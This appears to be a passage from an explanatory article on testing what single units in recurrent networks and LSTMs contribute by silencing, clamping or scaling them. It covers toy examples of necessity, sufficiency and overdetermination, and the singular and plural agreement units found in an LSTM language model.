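# Silencing and exciting single units in recurrent neural networks as a test of what they contribute

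## Recurrent units and how one is silenced or excited

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence one element at a time, such as the words of a sentence or the speed readings of a moving agent, and carries information from each step to the next. This information is a list of numbers, each the value of one unit, and the network recomputes the whole list at every step.

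A researcher can test what a single unit contributes by holding its value at zero, or driving it to a chosen value, while the trained network runs, and then comparing the output with that of the undisturbed network. The idea comes from biology. *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (Xin, Lin and Yu, 2019) models its experiments on roundworm studies in which biologists note which neurons are active during a reaction, dissect those neurons, and check whether the same stimulus still triggers the reaction. Neuroscientists can now also use light to control genetically targeted neurons, a technique called optogenetics, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) presents as a forerunner of causal experiments on artificial networks. Such experiments are much easier on an artificial network than on a worm because the experimenter can read every unit exactly, change one without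 touching its neighbours, undo the change and run the same input again.

### Why watching a unit is not enough

An easier method is to record the units over many inputs without changing them. A researcher can look for a unit whose value rises and falls with some feature, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural, or train a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the feature from the unit values. But a unit can correlate with a feature that the network never uses. A plural noun in the input will affect many units at once, whether or not later computation depends on those effects.

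Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky (2021), in *Probing Artificial Neural Networks*, cite an experiment by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes could read out a property that the experimenters had inserted at random into half of the inputs. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that the property matters to the task. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that a probe may be detecting another feature that is correlated with the one of interest.

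Units that look alike in recordings can also differ in what they contribute. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained networks to move along a virtual track and stop at a reward. Silencing units one at a time revealed that those with similar activity profiles could differ markedly in how much they affected the stopping, which recording alone would not have shown. An intervention also lets a researcher ask whether a unit is necessary for a behaviour (the behaviour fails without it) or sufficient (setting the unit alone produces it).

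### From one time step to the next

The simplest recurrent network follows a single equation:

h(t) = φ(W·h(t−1) + U·x(t) + b)

Here x(t) is the input at time step t, and h(t) is the hidden state, the list of all unit values at that step. W and U are tables of weights, b is a list of constants, and φ is a fixed function applied to each unit separately. Training sets W, U and b, which stay fixed afterwards. The network is recurrent because h(t−1) appears on the right-hand side. Each unit's new value depends on the values of all the units one step earlier, which in turn depended on those a step before, so an early input can affect the hidden state many steps later.

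The choice of φ fixes the range of values a unit can take, which changes what "silencing" a unit means. The version in *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) uses the hyperbolic tangent, tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Hawes and Nolan's main network, with 512 units, uses the rectified linear function (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive numbers alone, so its units can never go below zero.

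A readout then turns the hidden state into a prediction or an action. In the network of Xin and colleagues, which labels words as names of people, places, organisations and so on, the readout is about as simple as a readout can be. For each label it multiplies every unit's value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The contribution of unit i to label j at that step is then just the weight times the value:

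contribution = w(i,j) · h(i,t)

Hawes and Nolan put four more layers between the hidden state and the outputs for "stop" and "go", so a unit's effect on those outputs is no longer a single product.

A unit influences the current output through the readout, and it influences every unit at the next step through W. Setting its value to zero removes both influences. For part of their work, Hawes and Nolan removed only the second. They cut a unit's recurrent outputs and left its connections to the output layer intact, so any change in behaviour had to come from what the unit passes on to other units.

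### The LSTM and its two states

Simple recurrent networks are hard to train on long sequences, because the signals that adjust the weights tend to shrink or blow up as training traces them back through many steps. Long short-term memory (LSTM) is a design that eases this problem, and most of the single-unit experiments on language use it. Behind each unit of an LSTM sits a stored value, the cell state c(t). Two equations govern it:

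c(t) = f(t)·c(t−1) + i(t)·g(t)

h(t) = o(t)·tanh(c(t))

The multiplications are done unit by unit. The quantity g(t) is a candidate for new content, with a value between −1 and 1. The other three letters stand for gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1. The network recomputes them at every step from the current input and the previous hidden state, using separate weights for each gate.

The forget gate f(t) sets how much of the old cell state the unit keeps, from nothing at 0 to everything at 1. The input gate i(t) sets how much of the candidate enters the cell. The output gate o(t) sets how much of the cell state passes into the hidden state, and only the hidden state reaches the readout and the other units. *Optimizing and Contrasting Recurrent Neural Network Architectures* (2015) explains that the output gate lets a cell hold information that is irrelevant to the current output but may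 matter later.

To make the verb agree with its subject in "the boy near the cars greets", the network has to carry "singular" from "boy" to the verb, past a plural noun. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) describe how one unit could do this. The input gate opens at "boy" and the cell stores the number. Across "near the cars", the input gate stays near 0 and the forget gate near 1, so the cell keeps the stored value. The output gate opens just before the verb.

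Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015), in *LSTM*, compared the standard design with eight variants, some of which lacked a gate, and found that the forget gate and the output activation function (the tanh in the second equation) were the most critical parts. They trained every variant from scratch, so their result concerns the design of LSTMs in general. Silencing a unit in a trained network is a different test because the network has no chance to learn to compensate.

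### The experiment, step by step

The researcher freezes the weights of a trained network, runs it on a set of inputs whose correct outputs are known, and records what it produces. The researcher then chooses one unit and runs the same inputs again. This time, at every step, a line of code overwrites that unit's value after the network computes it and before anything else uses it. The other units follow their usual equations, so they respond to the altered value at the next step. The researcher compares the two sets of outputs over all the inputs, restores the unit, and repeats the process with another.

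Silencing one unit only requires running the test set a second time, so it is feasible to test every unit in a network. The language model of Lakretz and colleagues has 1,300 units in two layers. They fixed each unit in turn at zero and tested the model on sets of 600 sentences for every combination of singular and plural nouns. Testing every combination of units is much less feasible, since a network of that size has 844,350 pairs alone. The follow-up work, *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), therefore ranked the units by how much silencing each one alone damaged performance, then silenced the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten.

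Comparing disturbed and undisturbed runs needs more care when the network's output affects its next input. An agent that stops too early receives different speed signals from then on, and soon the two runs have little in common. Randomness in the task makes them differ even more. To measure the influence of single units, Hawes and Nolan fed the network inputs computed in advance, with the speed held constant, so that two runs differed only in the unit under test.

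### Ways of overriding a value

A lesion, which many papers call ablation, holds the unit's value at zero for the whole run. Some researchers cut connections instead. *Generation mechanism of cell assembly to store information about hand recognition* (2019) describes setting the weights into and out of a group of hidden units to zero. The two procedures have the same effect on the rest of the network, because a unit passes on nothing if either its value or its outgoing weights are zero.

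Clamping a unit means holding it at a fixed value over several time steps, whatever its inputs. A lesion is a clamp at zero. A clamp at a value well away from zero excites the unit, driving its value up or further in the direction that represents the feature under study.

Scaling multiplies the unit's value by a factor at each step. Hawes and Nolan scaled small groups of units by factors including 0.3 and 2.25. Unlike a clamp, scaling preserves the timing of the unit's activity and changes only its size. It also allows a graded test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports one on a current language model, which isn't recurrent. The test varied the factor for one neuron from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.25 and measured the probabilities of competing answers at each setting. Scaling cannot switch on a unit whose value is zero, because zero times any factor is still zero.

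Researchers can also add a constant drive to the unit's input, so that the unit still responds to its other inputs. *A mechanistic theory of planning in prefrontal cortex* uses this method in simulations, with stimulation strengths from 0 to 10. It stimulates a whole pattern of units at once, but the same procedure works for a single unit.

All of these interventions can last for the whole run or part of it. The shortest is a pulse, which changes a value at a single time step. Its effect may persist, grow or die away, depending on the rest of the network. Hawes and Nolan altered the speed input for one step and found that the network's internal estimate of location went wrong immediately, then returned to its expected value on the next step. They applied the pulse to the input rather than to a unit, but the result shows how quickly a network can cancel a brief disturbance. The network cannot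 cancel a clamp this way, because the experimenter sets the value again at every step.

Brief interventions help answer questions about timing. *A context-free model of savings in motor learning* shifted the hidden activity of a network that controls a simulated arm, but only while the network was preparing to move. It then measured how far the hand strayed from a straight path during the movement, with no further intervention. Because muscle activity changed little or not at all before the movement, any effect on the path had to come through the hidden state.

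### Overriding the hidden state or the cell state

A simple recurrent network carries information from one time step to the next only in its hidden state. Setting a unit to zero once therefore erases the information it held, unless other units carry the same information. An LSTM also has a cell state, so one can intervene on either the hidden state or the cell state.

Suppose a unit has a cell state of −1.5 and an output gate at 0.9. Its hidden value is 0.9 × tanh(−1.5), or about −0.81. If the experimenter sets the hidden value to zero for one step, the readout and the other units receive zero, but the cell state stays at −1.5. At the next step, with the forget gate near 1 and the input gate near 0, the hidden value returns to roughly −0.81. If the experimenter sets the cell state to zero instead, the stored content is lost, and the hidden value stays near zero until the input gate lets something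 new in.

If a lesion lasts the whole run, setting a unit's cell state to zero affects the other units in the same way as setting its hidden value to zero. A cell state of zero gives a hidden value of zero whatever the output gate does, and the other units receive only the hidden value. In the LSTM variant that Greff and colleagues take as their standard, "peephole" connections also feed the cell state into the gates. The result still holds there, because each cell feeds only the gates of its own unit. So it matters little that Xin and colleagues define their lesion as setting the hidden value to zero, while Lakretz and colleagues write only of fixing a unit's "activation".

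The effect of exciting a unit depends on whether the hidden value or the cell state is clamped. Clamping the hidden value sends a constant signal to the rest of the network at every step, including steps at which the output gate would normally have blocked it. If the cell state is clamped instead, the signal reaches the rest of the network only when the output gate is open. The cell state can also go below −1 or above 1, whereas the hidden value cannot.

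### What zero means, and which way is up

In a ReLU network, zero is the lowest value a unit can have, and a lesion that sets the unit to zero turns it off. The hidden values of an LSTM range from −1 to 1, so the same lesion raises a unit at −0.8 by as much as it lowers a unit at 0.8. Whether zero is neutral for a given unit depends on the values it normally takes, which is why some experimenters substitute other values, such as the unit's average.

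The sign of a unit's value has no fixed meaning. Lakretz and colleagues found a unit that represents singular subjects with negative values, and its cell state is below −1 just before the verb. Its weights to singular verb forms are also negative, so multiplying the two gives a positive contribution, and a lower value makes a singular verb more probable. Exciting this unit, in the sense of strengthening "singular", therefore means lowering its value. Xin and colleagues make the same point more generally when they judge a unit by the signed product of its value and weight.

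### Measuring the effect

The most common measure is the drop in accuracy. For agreement, Lakretz and colleagues define accuracy as the proportion of sentences in which the model gives the correct verb form a higher likelihood than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. Accuracy is easy to interpret, but it changes only when the model's answer switches between right and wrong.

The log-odds of two candidate outputs, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, can reveal effects too small to change accuracy. With a softmax readout directly on the hidden state, each unit adds its value times the difference between its weights to the two candidates. In an invented example, a unit at −0.9 has a weight of −2 to "greets" and 1 to "greet", so it adds −0.9 × (−3), or 2.7, in favour of "greets". Zeroing the unit at the moment of prediction removes exactly 2.7. If the lesion began earlier,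 the other units will have shifted as well, and the total change may be larger or smaller. If the rest of the network contributes 2 in the same direction, zeroing the unit at prediction lowers the odds for "greets" from about 110 to 1 to about 7 to 1. The model still gets the verb right, so accuracy doesn't change. If the rest of the network contributes −1 instead, the same lesion makes the model choose "greet".

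Silencing or exciting a unit can substantially change a network's output without changing its accuracy score. *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks* (2018) describes removing single units from LSTMs with 128 units. In some of the tests, the error rate stayed the same whichever unit was removed. The units may contribute equally, or the error rate may be too coarse to show differences between them. For tasks with a numerical answer, the paper uses the mean absolute error, which can change without an output crossing a threshold.

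When the network chooses actions, the natural measure of a unit's effect is how the action shifts. Hawes and Nolan compute the probability of stopping at each point along the track, find the peak, and measure how far it moves when they cut a unit's recurrent outputs. The shift has a direction as well as a size, because the agent can stop too early or too late.

With any measure, the average effect of silencing units depends on which words are included. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (2020) describes lesioning a group of ten units in an LSTM language model and recording the change in the probability of the correct next word. Averaged over all words, the probability fell less than when ten randomly chosen units were lesioned, but at the last word of a sentence it fell more.

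## What changing one unit can show

Accuracy, log-odds and an agent's stopping point all compare the same two things, a run with an override and a run without one. Let y(x) be the network's output on an input sequence x, and let y(x | h(i) := v) be its output on the same sequence while the experimenter holds unit i at the value v. The effect of the override is

effect(i, v, x) = y(x | h(i) := v) − y(x)

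A lesion is the case v = 0. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls this quantity the total effect, because the change can spread through the rest of the network before it reaches the output.

The formula can give a different number for every v and every x, although people often speak of "the effect of unit i" as if it were one number. In the earlier example, zeroing a unit at −0.9 lowered the log-odds of "greets" by 2.7. Clamping it at −1 instead would raise them by 0.3, and clamping it at 0.9 would lower them by 5.4. Zeroing the same unit can also have the opposite effect in another sentence. If the unit were at 0.1 there, zeroing it would raise the log-odds of "greets" by 0.3.

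The effect of changing one unit also depends on what the other units are doing. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, attribute this to nonlinear interactions between units. They distinguish a unit's receptive field (what it responds to) from its projective field (what it does to the output). In ResNet-50, an image classifier whose hidden units use ReLU, they found that a very active unit can lower the output, which cannot be inferred from its activation value alone.

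Most papers report an average over many inputs, which can hide effects on individual inputs. If a lesion raises the output by 2 on half the inputs and lowers it by 2 on the other half, the average effect is zero. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) therefore separate the claim that an intervention changes behaviour on average from the claim that it would have changed the output for one particular input. They regard claims about particular inputs as largely unverifiable in language models without further supervision. That seems too pessimistic for a single unit in a frozen recurrent network. As McGrath and colleagues point out, the researcher knows the network's causal structure down to the individual parameters, so rerunning that input with the override in place is enough to test the claim. Rerunning can't show what the override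 would do on inputs nobody has tried, so the caution from Joshi, Mueller and colleagues still applies to those.

### Necessity and sufficiency

A unit is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour fails when the experimenter lesions that unit and lets the rest of the network run. To test this, the experimenter sets the unit's value to zero on inputs where the behaviour normally occurs. A unit is sufficient if setting it alone to some value produces the behaviour on inputs where it would not otherwise occur, so the experimenter searches for such a value.

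This usage of "necessary" and "sufficient" comes from genetics. In *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, Anderson and Sternberg (2019) explain that geneticists call a gene necessary for a process if a mutation that removes the gene's function prevents the process. They call it sufficient if a mutation that adds function makes the process occur in excess, or at a time or place where it normally does not.

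Logicians use "necessary" and "sufficient" more strictly than experimenters do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives the example that water and oxygen are necessary for human life, because there would be no human life without them. Being a bachelor is sufficient for being unmarried, because no further fact about the man is needed. A unit is never sufficient in this sense, since exciting it does nothing without a readout and a working network around it.

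Neither experimental result implies the other. *Consilience in Causation* treats sufficiency and necessity as two independent dimensions of causation. A cause may always produce its effect even though other causes can produce it too, or it may be required for the effect but often fail to produce it. Yet a write-up can easily claim one when the experiment showed only the other. Joshi and colleagues describe the usual pattern, in which an experiment shows that changing a component shifts a behaviour, and the paper then calls that component *the* mechanism. They annotated 186 claims in 50 papers on the internals of models and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary and don't conclude that the findings are unreliable.

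Some researchers also test sufficiency by keeping the chosen units and removing the rest. When Melander and colleagues did this with groups of channels in ResNet-50, the resulting networks could accurately identify only the targeted class. A single recurrent unit would rarely pass such a test, because it usually relies on other units for its input.

### Two units that store the same bit

Suppose a network sees one bit, 0 or 1, at the first time step and has to report it some steps later. Two units, h1 and h2, each copy the bit and hold it. The readout computes

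y = 4·min(1, h1 + h2) − 2

and a positive output stands for 1, a negative output for 0.

If the bit is 1, both units are at 1. Their sum is 2, which the minimum caps at 1, and the output is 2. Setting either unit to zero reduces the sum to 1, so the output stays at 2. Setting both to zero drops the output to −2, which is wrong. If the bit is 0, the output is normally −2, and driving either unit to 1 changes it to 2. Each unit is therefore sufficient for an output of 2, but neither is necessary.

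Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has two or more causes that would each have been enough to produce it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with a standard case in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at the same bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so a test that removes one rock at a time would wrongly suggest that neither broke it.

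In the two-unit network, lesioning either unit alone has an effect of 0 and lesioning both has an effect of −4, so the single effects don't add up to the joint one. Lesioning h2 has an effect of 0 while h1 is working and −4 once h1 is lesioned, although h2 and its connections are the same in both cases. Shapley values, a method from game theory, divide a joint effect like this among the units.

Using a different readout changes these results but doesn't change anything that a recording would pick up. The table compares the capped readout with an additive readout, 2·(h1 + h2) − 2, and a joint readout, 4·max(0, h1 + h2 − 1) − 2.

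| Condition | Capped readout | Additive readout | Joint readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bit 1, undisturbed | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Bit 1, one unit at zero | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Bit 1, both units at zero | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Bit 0, undisturbed | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Bit 0, one unit driven to 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Without intervention, the three networks have the same unit values and outputs. Under the joint readout, each unit is necessary but not sufficient, while under the capped readout, each is sufficient but not necessary. Under the additive readout, overriding one unit moves the output halfway, to 0.

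Researchers who study circuits in language models call these arrangements OR, ADDER and AND gates. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains which interventions detect which gate. Activation patching runs a model on a "clean" input, which produces the behaviour of interest, and a "corrupted" input, which does not, and copies values from one run into the other. Putting a corrupted value into the clean run, called noising, detects both inputs of an AND gate and neither input of an OR gate. Putting a clean value into the corrupted run, called denoising, does the opposite. In the two-unit network, if bit 1 is the clean input and bit 0 is the corrupted one, noising a unit is the same as lesioning it and denoising it is the same as exciting it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) uses this difference between noising and denoising to classify connections, labelling those that only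 noising detects as AND and those that only denoising detects as OR.

Mueller concludes that researchers should silence a unit when it is active, drive it when it is inactive, and count it as a cause if either intervention changes the behaviour. This takes twice as many runs as silencing alone, but far fewer than testing every pair of units.

Silencing units cumulatively doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a researcher goes through the units in order and leaves each one silent if the output has not changed. In the capped network, silencing h1 changes nothing, so it stays silent. Silencing h2 then flips the answer, and the researcher credits h2 alone. Starting with h2 would have led them to credit h1 instead. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) derives the counterpart of this result for denoising, where a greedy search recovers only one input of an AND gate, and which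 one depends on the search order. If the researcher first ranks units by the effect of silencing each one alone, as in the follow-up to the work of Lakretz and colleagues, h1 and h2 both score zero and rank alongside units that do nothing.

It is less clear how often trained networks contain anything like the capped readout. *Representation in large language models* (2025) describes redundancy as ubiquitous in biological and artificial networks, and Mueller notes that engineers can prune many networks heavily without much loss of performance. But he concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated exact, simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and he expects that several causes of one effect will usually add up, so that each has a measurable effect. If so, single lesions will more often understate a unit's role than miss it completely. Mueller does find documented cases of a form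 of self-repair in trained networks, where a backup contributes only once the main component is gone, so lesioning the backup alone would not reveal its role.

*From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* discusses a similar case in the brain. Several studies had argued that the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus, is not necessary for retrieving memories, yet activating it turned out to be sufficient to drive retrieval. The paper concludes that when a task still succeeds without a brain area, that area is dispensable only under the conditions of that experiment.

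### A relay, and why timing matters

In the two-unit network, both units reach the output directly. In a recurrent network, a unit can also matter only through what it passes on to other units at later steps. The smallest example has a unit a that keeps its own value and a unit b that copies the value a had one step earlier. Only b reaches the output:

a(t) = a(t−1)

b(t) = a(t−1)

y(t) = b(t)

Suppose a is 1 from step 0. Without intervention, the output is 1 from step 1 on. The experimenter sets a to 0 only at step 3. The output at step 3 is still 1, because b has copied a's value from step 2. At step 4, b copies the 0 and the output falls to 0. It stays there because a keeps its own value, which is now 0.

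| Intervention | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| a at zero at step 3 only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b at zero at step 3 only | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a at zero from step 1 on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b at zero from step 1 on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lesioning either unit for the whole run gives the same output at step 5, so both units look equally necessary. Brief lesions show the difference between them. Briefly zeroing a causes delayed and permanent damage, as one would expect of a unit that stores the information, while zeroing b causes immediate damage that lasts one step. An experimenter who silences a at step 3 and checks the output only at step 3 will wrongly conclude that a contributes nothing, even though silencing it at step 2 would have ruined that output.

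The relay separates a unit's direct effect from its effect through recurrence. McGrath and colleagues define the direct effect as the change in the output when the experimenter alters one variable and holds every other at its undisturbed value:

direct effect = y(x | h(i) := v, all other units as before) − y(x)

Their definition concerns transformers, the design behind current language models, but it also applies to a recurrent network if each unit at each time step counts as a separate variable. Zeroing a at step 3 then has no direct effect on any output, but it changes the output by −1 at every step from step 4 on through recurrence. Zeroing b at step 3 has a direct effect of −1 on the output at step 3 and no effect through recurrence. In a real network, most units will have both kinds of effect. Hawes and Nolan isolated the effect through recurrence by cutting only a unit's recurrent outputs.

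If the readout is a weighted sum, the two kinds of effect add up exactly. Writing Δh for the change in a unit's value at the step where the experimenter reads the output,

change in score = w(i)·Δh(i) + the sum of w(j)·Δh(j) over all other units j

Suppose a unit at 0.8 has a weight of 1.5, and the experimenter has held it at zero for several steps. The direct effect on the score is 1.5 × (−0.8) = −1.2. If the other units have meanwhile shifted in a way that adds 0.9, the total change is only −0.3. The total effect can therefore be small even when the direct effect is large. McGrath and colleagues describe the extreme case, which they call erasure, where one component adds an amount to the output and another subtracts the same amount. Silencing the first component then leaves the output unchanged, because the subtraction disappears too.

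Even if a changes b and b changes the output, a may not change the output. Mueller shows this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker and makes the hiker duck, which saves the hiker's life. But the boulder didn't save the hiker, who would have lived anyway had it never moved. The same thing happens in the relay if a also feeds a unit c, which copies it just as b does, and the readout computes b − c. Silencing a changes b, and changing b alone changes the output, yet silencing a leaves the output unchanged at zero. In the original relay, a does influence the output, because b is the only route between them. Mueller calls a node like b a causal bottleneck and sees no reason to expect many of them among single units.

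Researchers who keep only the units whose lesion changes the final output may therefore discard units that explain how the others get their values. The y in the effect formula can also be the value of another internal unit. Mueller tried this on Pythia 70M, a small transformer language model. An earlier analysis had found an internal feature that promotes the next item of a numbered list, but no features that fed into it. When he repeated the analysis with that feature's value as the output, he found a chain from features that detect particular numbers, to features that detect sequences of numbers in any order, to features that detect increasing sequences. For LSTMs, he suggests asking which components write to the state that passes between time steps and which erase from it.

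### A necessary unit that carries no information

A lesion can abolish a behaviour even if the unit has nothing to do with the content of the answer. Let a unit s store the bit as +1 or −1, and let a unit g sit at 1 whatever the input. The readout multiplies them:

y = 2·g·s

The network outputs 2 for one value of the bit and −2 for the other. Setting either g or s to zero makes the output 0 in both cases, so the network can no longer report the bit. But g has the same value on every input, so no probe could recover the bit from it, and someone who looked only at the lesions might wrongly conclude that g stores the bit. A unit like g would have an obvious role in an LSTM, where its constant value could help hold open the output gates of other units.

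Exciting the two units shows how their effects differ. Setting s to +1 gives an output of 2 whatever the bit was. Setting g to 2 doubles the output, and setting it to −1 reverses every answer, but in both cases the result still depends on s. No value of g gives an output of 2 for both bits.

Anderson and Sternberg discuss a similar distinction in biology, between permissive and instructive factors. A car needs petrol to move, but it goes no faster on a full tank than on a half-full one, so petrol is permissive. The accelerator is instructive, because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. Removing either one stops the car, so only increasing them shows the difference. They discuss this in answer to the worry that destroying the neurons that control an animal's legs might abolish aggression just by leaving the animal less energetic. The unit g fits the distinction only partly, because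 its role depends on what the experimenter measures. Raising g above 1 changes none of the answers, so g behaves like petrol if the experimenter scores accuracy, but it behaves like the accelerator if the experimenter measures the size of the output.

The result also depends on the replacement value. Setting a unit to zero tests whether the network needs it to be on, while setting it to its average tests whether the network needs it to vary. If the two bits are equally common, the average over all inputs is 0 for s and 1 for g. Replacing s with its average therefore abolishes the behaviour, while replacing g with its average changes nothing.

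### Double dissociation

Lesioning g would also ruin any other task whose signal it multiplies. Testing a second task can therefore help show whether a unit serves one behaviour in particular. But if lesioning unit A ruins task 1 and spares task 2, task 1 may just be more fragile, and lesioning almost any unit might have had the same effect.

A double dissociation deals with this by adding a second unit, so that unit A affects only task 1 and unit B affects only task 2. Suppose the intact network scores 95 per cent on task 1 and 90 per cent on task 2. Lesioning A cuts task 1 to 60 per cent and doesn't change task 2, while lesioning B cuts task 2 to 55 per cent and doesn't change task 1. If the lesions differed only in how much general damage they did, the more damaging one would be at least as bad for both tasks. Here lesioning A is worse for task 1 and lesioning B is worse for task 2, so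 a difference in how fragile the tasks are can't explain the results.

Half of the evidence for a double dissociation still consists of null results, in which a lesion left one of the tasks unaffected. Unit A may contribute to task 2 even though its lesion doesn't impair that task, because another unit may duplicate its contribution, as h1 and h2 duplicate each other. A double dissociation therefore shows that the two tasks depend on the two units differently, but not that each unit contributes to only one task.

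Melander and colleagues made a comparison of this kind with groups of channels in their image classifier. Removing the 2 per cent of channels chosen for their contributions to the class "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left accuracy on the others largely unchanged. They repeated the test on many of the classifier's 1,000 classes, each time also checking another class chosen at random. It is therefore unlikely that accuracy fell just because the classifier is fragile, but the result concerns groups of channels and gives little information about any single one.

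### Whether necessity and sufficiency are the right goals

Neuroscientists disagree about whether these tests should be so central to their field. Gomez-Marin (2016), in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, uses the example of a cat chasing a mouse. If a researcher activates a circuit and the cat gives chase, the experiment shows that activating the circuit was enough when the rest of the cat was already working, but it doesn't show everything the chase requires. Gomez-Marin would call the circuit only "relatively sufficient", and would call a circuit whose removal stops the chase "contingent necessary". The network with the capped readout supports his view, since h1 becomes necessary as soon as h2 fails.

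Grace Lindsay makes a similar argument in The Transmitter's *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*. Experimenters who activate a brain area rarely know the state of the circuits between that area and the behaviour, and chemicals called neuromodulators can change how those circuits respond. Two laboratories with slightly different set-ups may therefore disagree about whether the same neurons are sufficient for the behaviour. She writes, "Sufficiency is always a conditional claim." This is also true of artificial networks, but there the experimenter can measure every downstream unit and report the conditions.

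Part of the dispute is about terminology. Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary*, object that biologists misapply a term from formal logic, and prefer "indispensable" and "inducing". Anderson and Sternberg reply that geneticists use the phrase as shorthand for the results of two experiments, and that nobody who calls a gene sufficient means that its DNA would be enough by itself in a test tube. The choice of term seems to matter little, provided that a paper reports which inputs and which values it used.

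A more serious question is whether the tests explain anything. Gomez-Marin thinks that intervening on a behaviour is not the same as explaining it, and that a model that generates the behaviour would teach us more. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017) also argues that different circuits can produce the same behaviour, so manipulating circuits can't replace carefully analysing the behaviour.

Anderson and Sternberg accept that the tests are only a first step, but they give a good reason for taking it. Researchers spent years studying genes and proteins that rose and fell with the body's daily clock but turned out only to follow it. They made progress when Konopka and Benzer discovered the *per* genes, which are central to the clock itself. Researchers who only record a recurrent network's units risk the same mistake. *Representation in large language models* defends interventions more broadly,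 arguing that every science that relies on them has to deal with overlapping causes, so an objection on that ground would count against much accepted work. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to give up interventions altogether, but it doesn't help to interpret a particular lesion that changed nothing.

Artificial networks also avoid two of the difficulties that Anderson and Sternberg raise. Neuroscientists usually silence and activate whole populations of neurons, so the neurons that make a population necessary may not be the ones that make it sufficient. In an artificial network, the experimenter can silence and activate the same unit. An animal may also take days or weeks to recover from surgery, which gives the rest of its brain time to compensate, whereas the artificial network's weights stay frozen.

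*Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) places causal manipulation at the lowest of the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: the problem a system solves, the algorithm it follows and the parts that carry out the algorithm. Lesions act on the parts, but they can also narrow down the algorithm, as the timing of the damage did for the relay. Anyone who has trained a network already has the model that Gomez-Marin asks for, one that generates the behaviour, and knows its every weight, but may still not know whether h1 and h2 back each other up or work only together. One lesion on an input where the bit is 1 would show which.

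## Silencing every unit in turn in language models

Lakretz and colleagues ran the same kind of test as in the two-unit examples on a much larger network, an English language model that Gulordava and colleagues had trained to predict the next word of Wikipedia text. It has two LSTM layers of 650 units each and a readout that scores 50,000 words. It had no explicit training in grammar, but it usually prefers the verb form that agrees with the subject. Lakretz and colleagues wanted to know whether the subject's number is carried by a few units or by many. If only a few carry it, silencing one of them should ruin agreement, whereas if many do, silencing any single unit should have little effect.

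The researchers silenced each unit in turn on sentences built from templates. The easiest template gave sentences like "the boy greets the guy". Others put adverbs, a name or a second noun between the subject and the verb. The hardest sentences had a second noun whose number differed from the subject's, as in "the boy near the cars greets", where the noun nearest the verb suggests the wrong verb form.

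### Two units that carry number

Two units had exceptional effects, and both are in the second layer, which feeds the readout. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. A dash means the lesion lowered accuracy by less than 10 points.

| Sentences | Intact | Unit 776 silenced | Unit 988 silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
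| the boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| the boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| the boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| the boys near Pat greet | 68.9 | 39.9 | – |
| the boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| the boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| sentences from a corpus | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

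Silencing unit 776 hurts agreement only with plural subjects, and silencing unit 988 hurts it only with singular subjects. Lakretz and colleagues therefore call them the plural unit and the singular unit. This is a double dissociation between plural and singular agreement.

Silencing either unit caused a drop of less than 10 points on the simplest sentences and on those with only "probably" or "most probably" before the verb. With "openly and deliberately" before the verb, the drop was 17 to 20 points, although the phrase contains no noun that the verb could wrongly agree with. The two units therefore seem to matter when the model has to retain the subject's number over several words, even without a competing noun.

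According to Lakretz and colleagues, these were the only units whose lesion consistently reduced accuracy to around chance on the hardest sentences. "Around chance" is loose, since the figures range from 39.9 to 63.7 per cent. The lowest is for "the boys near Pat greet", where the intact model already performed poorly and the lesioned model chose the incorrect singular verb more than half the time.

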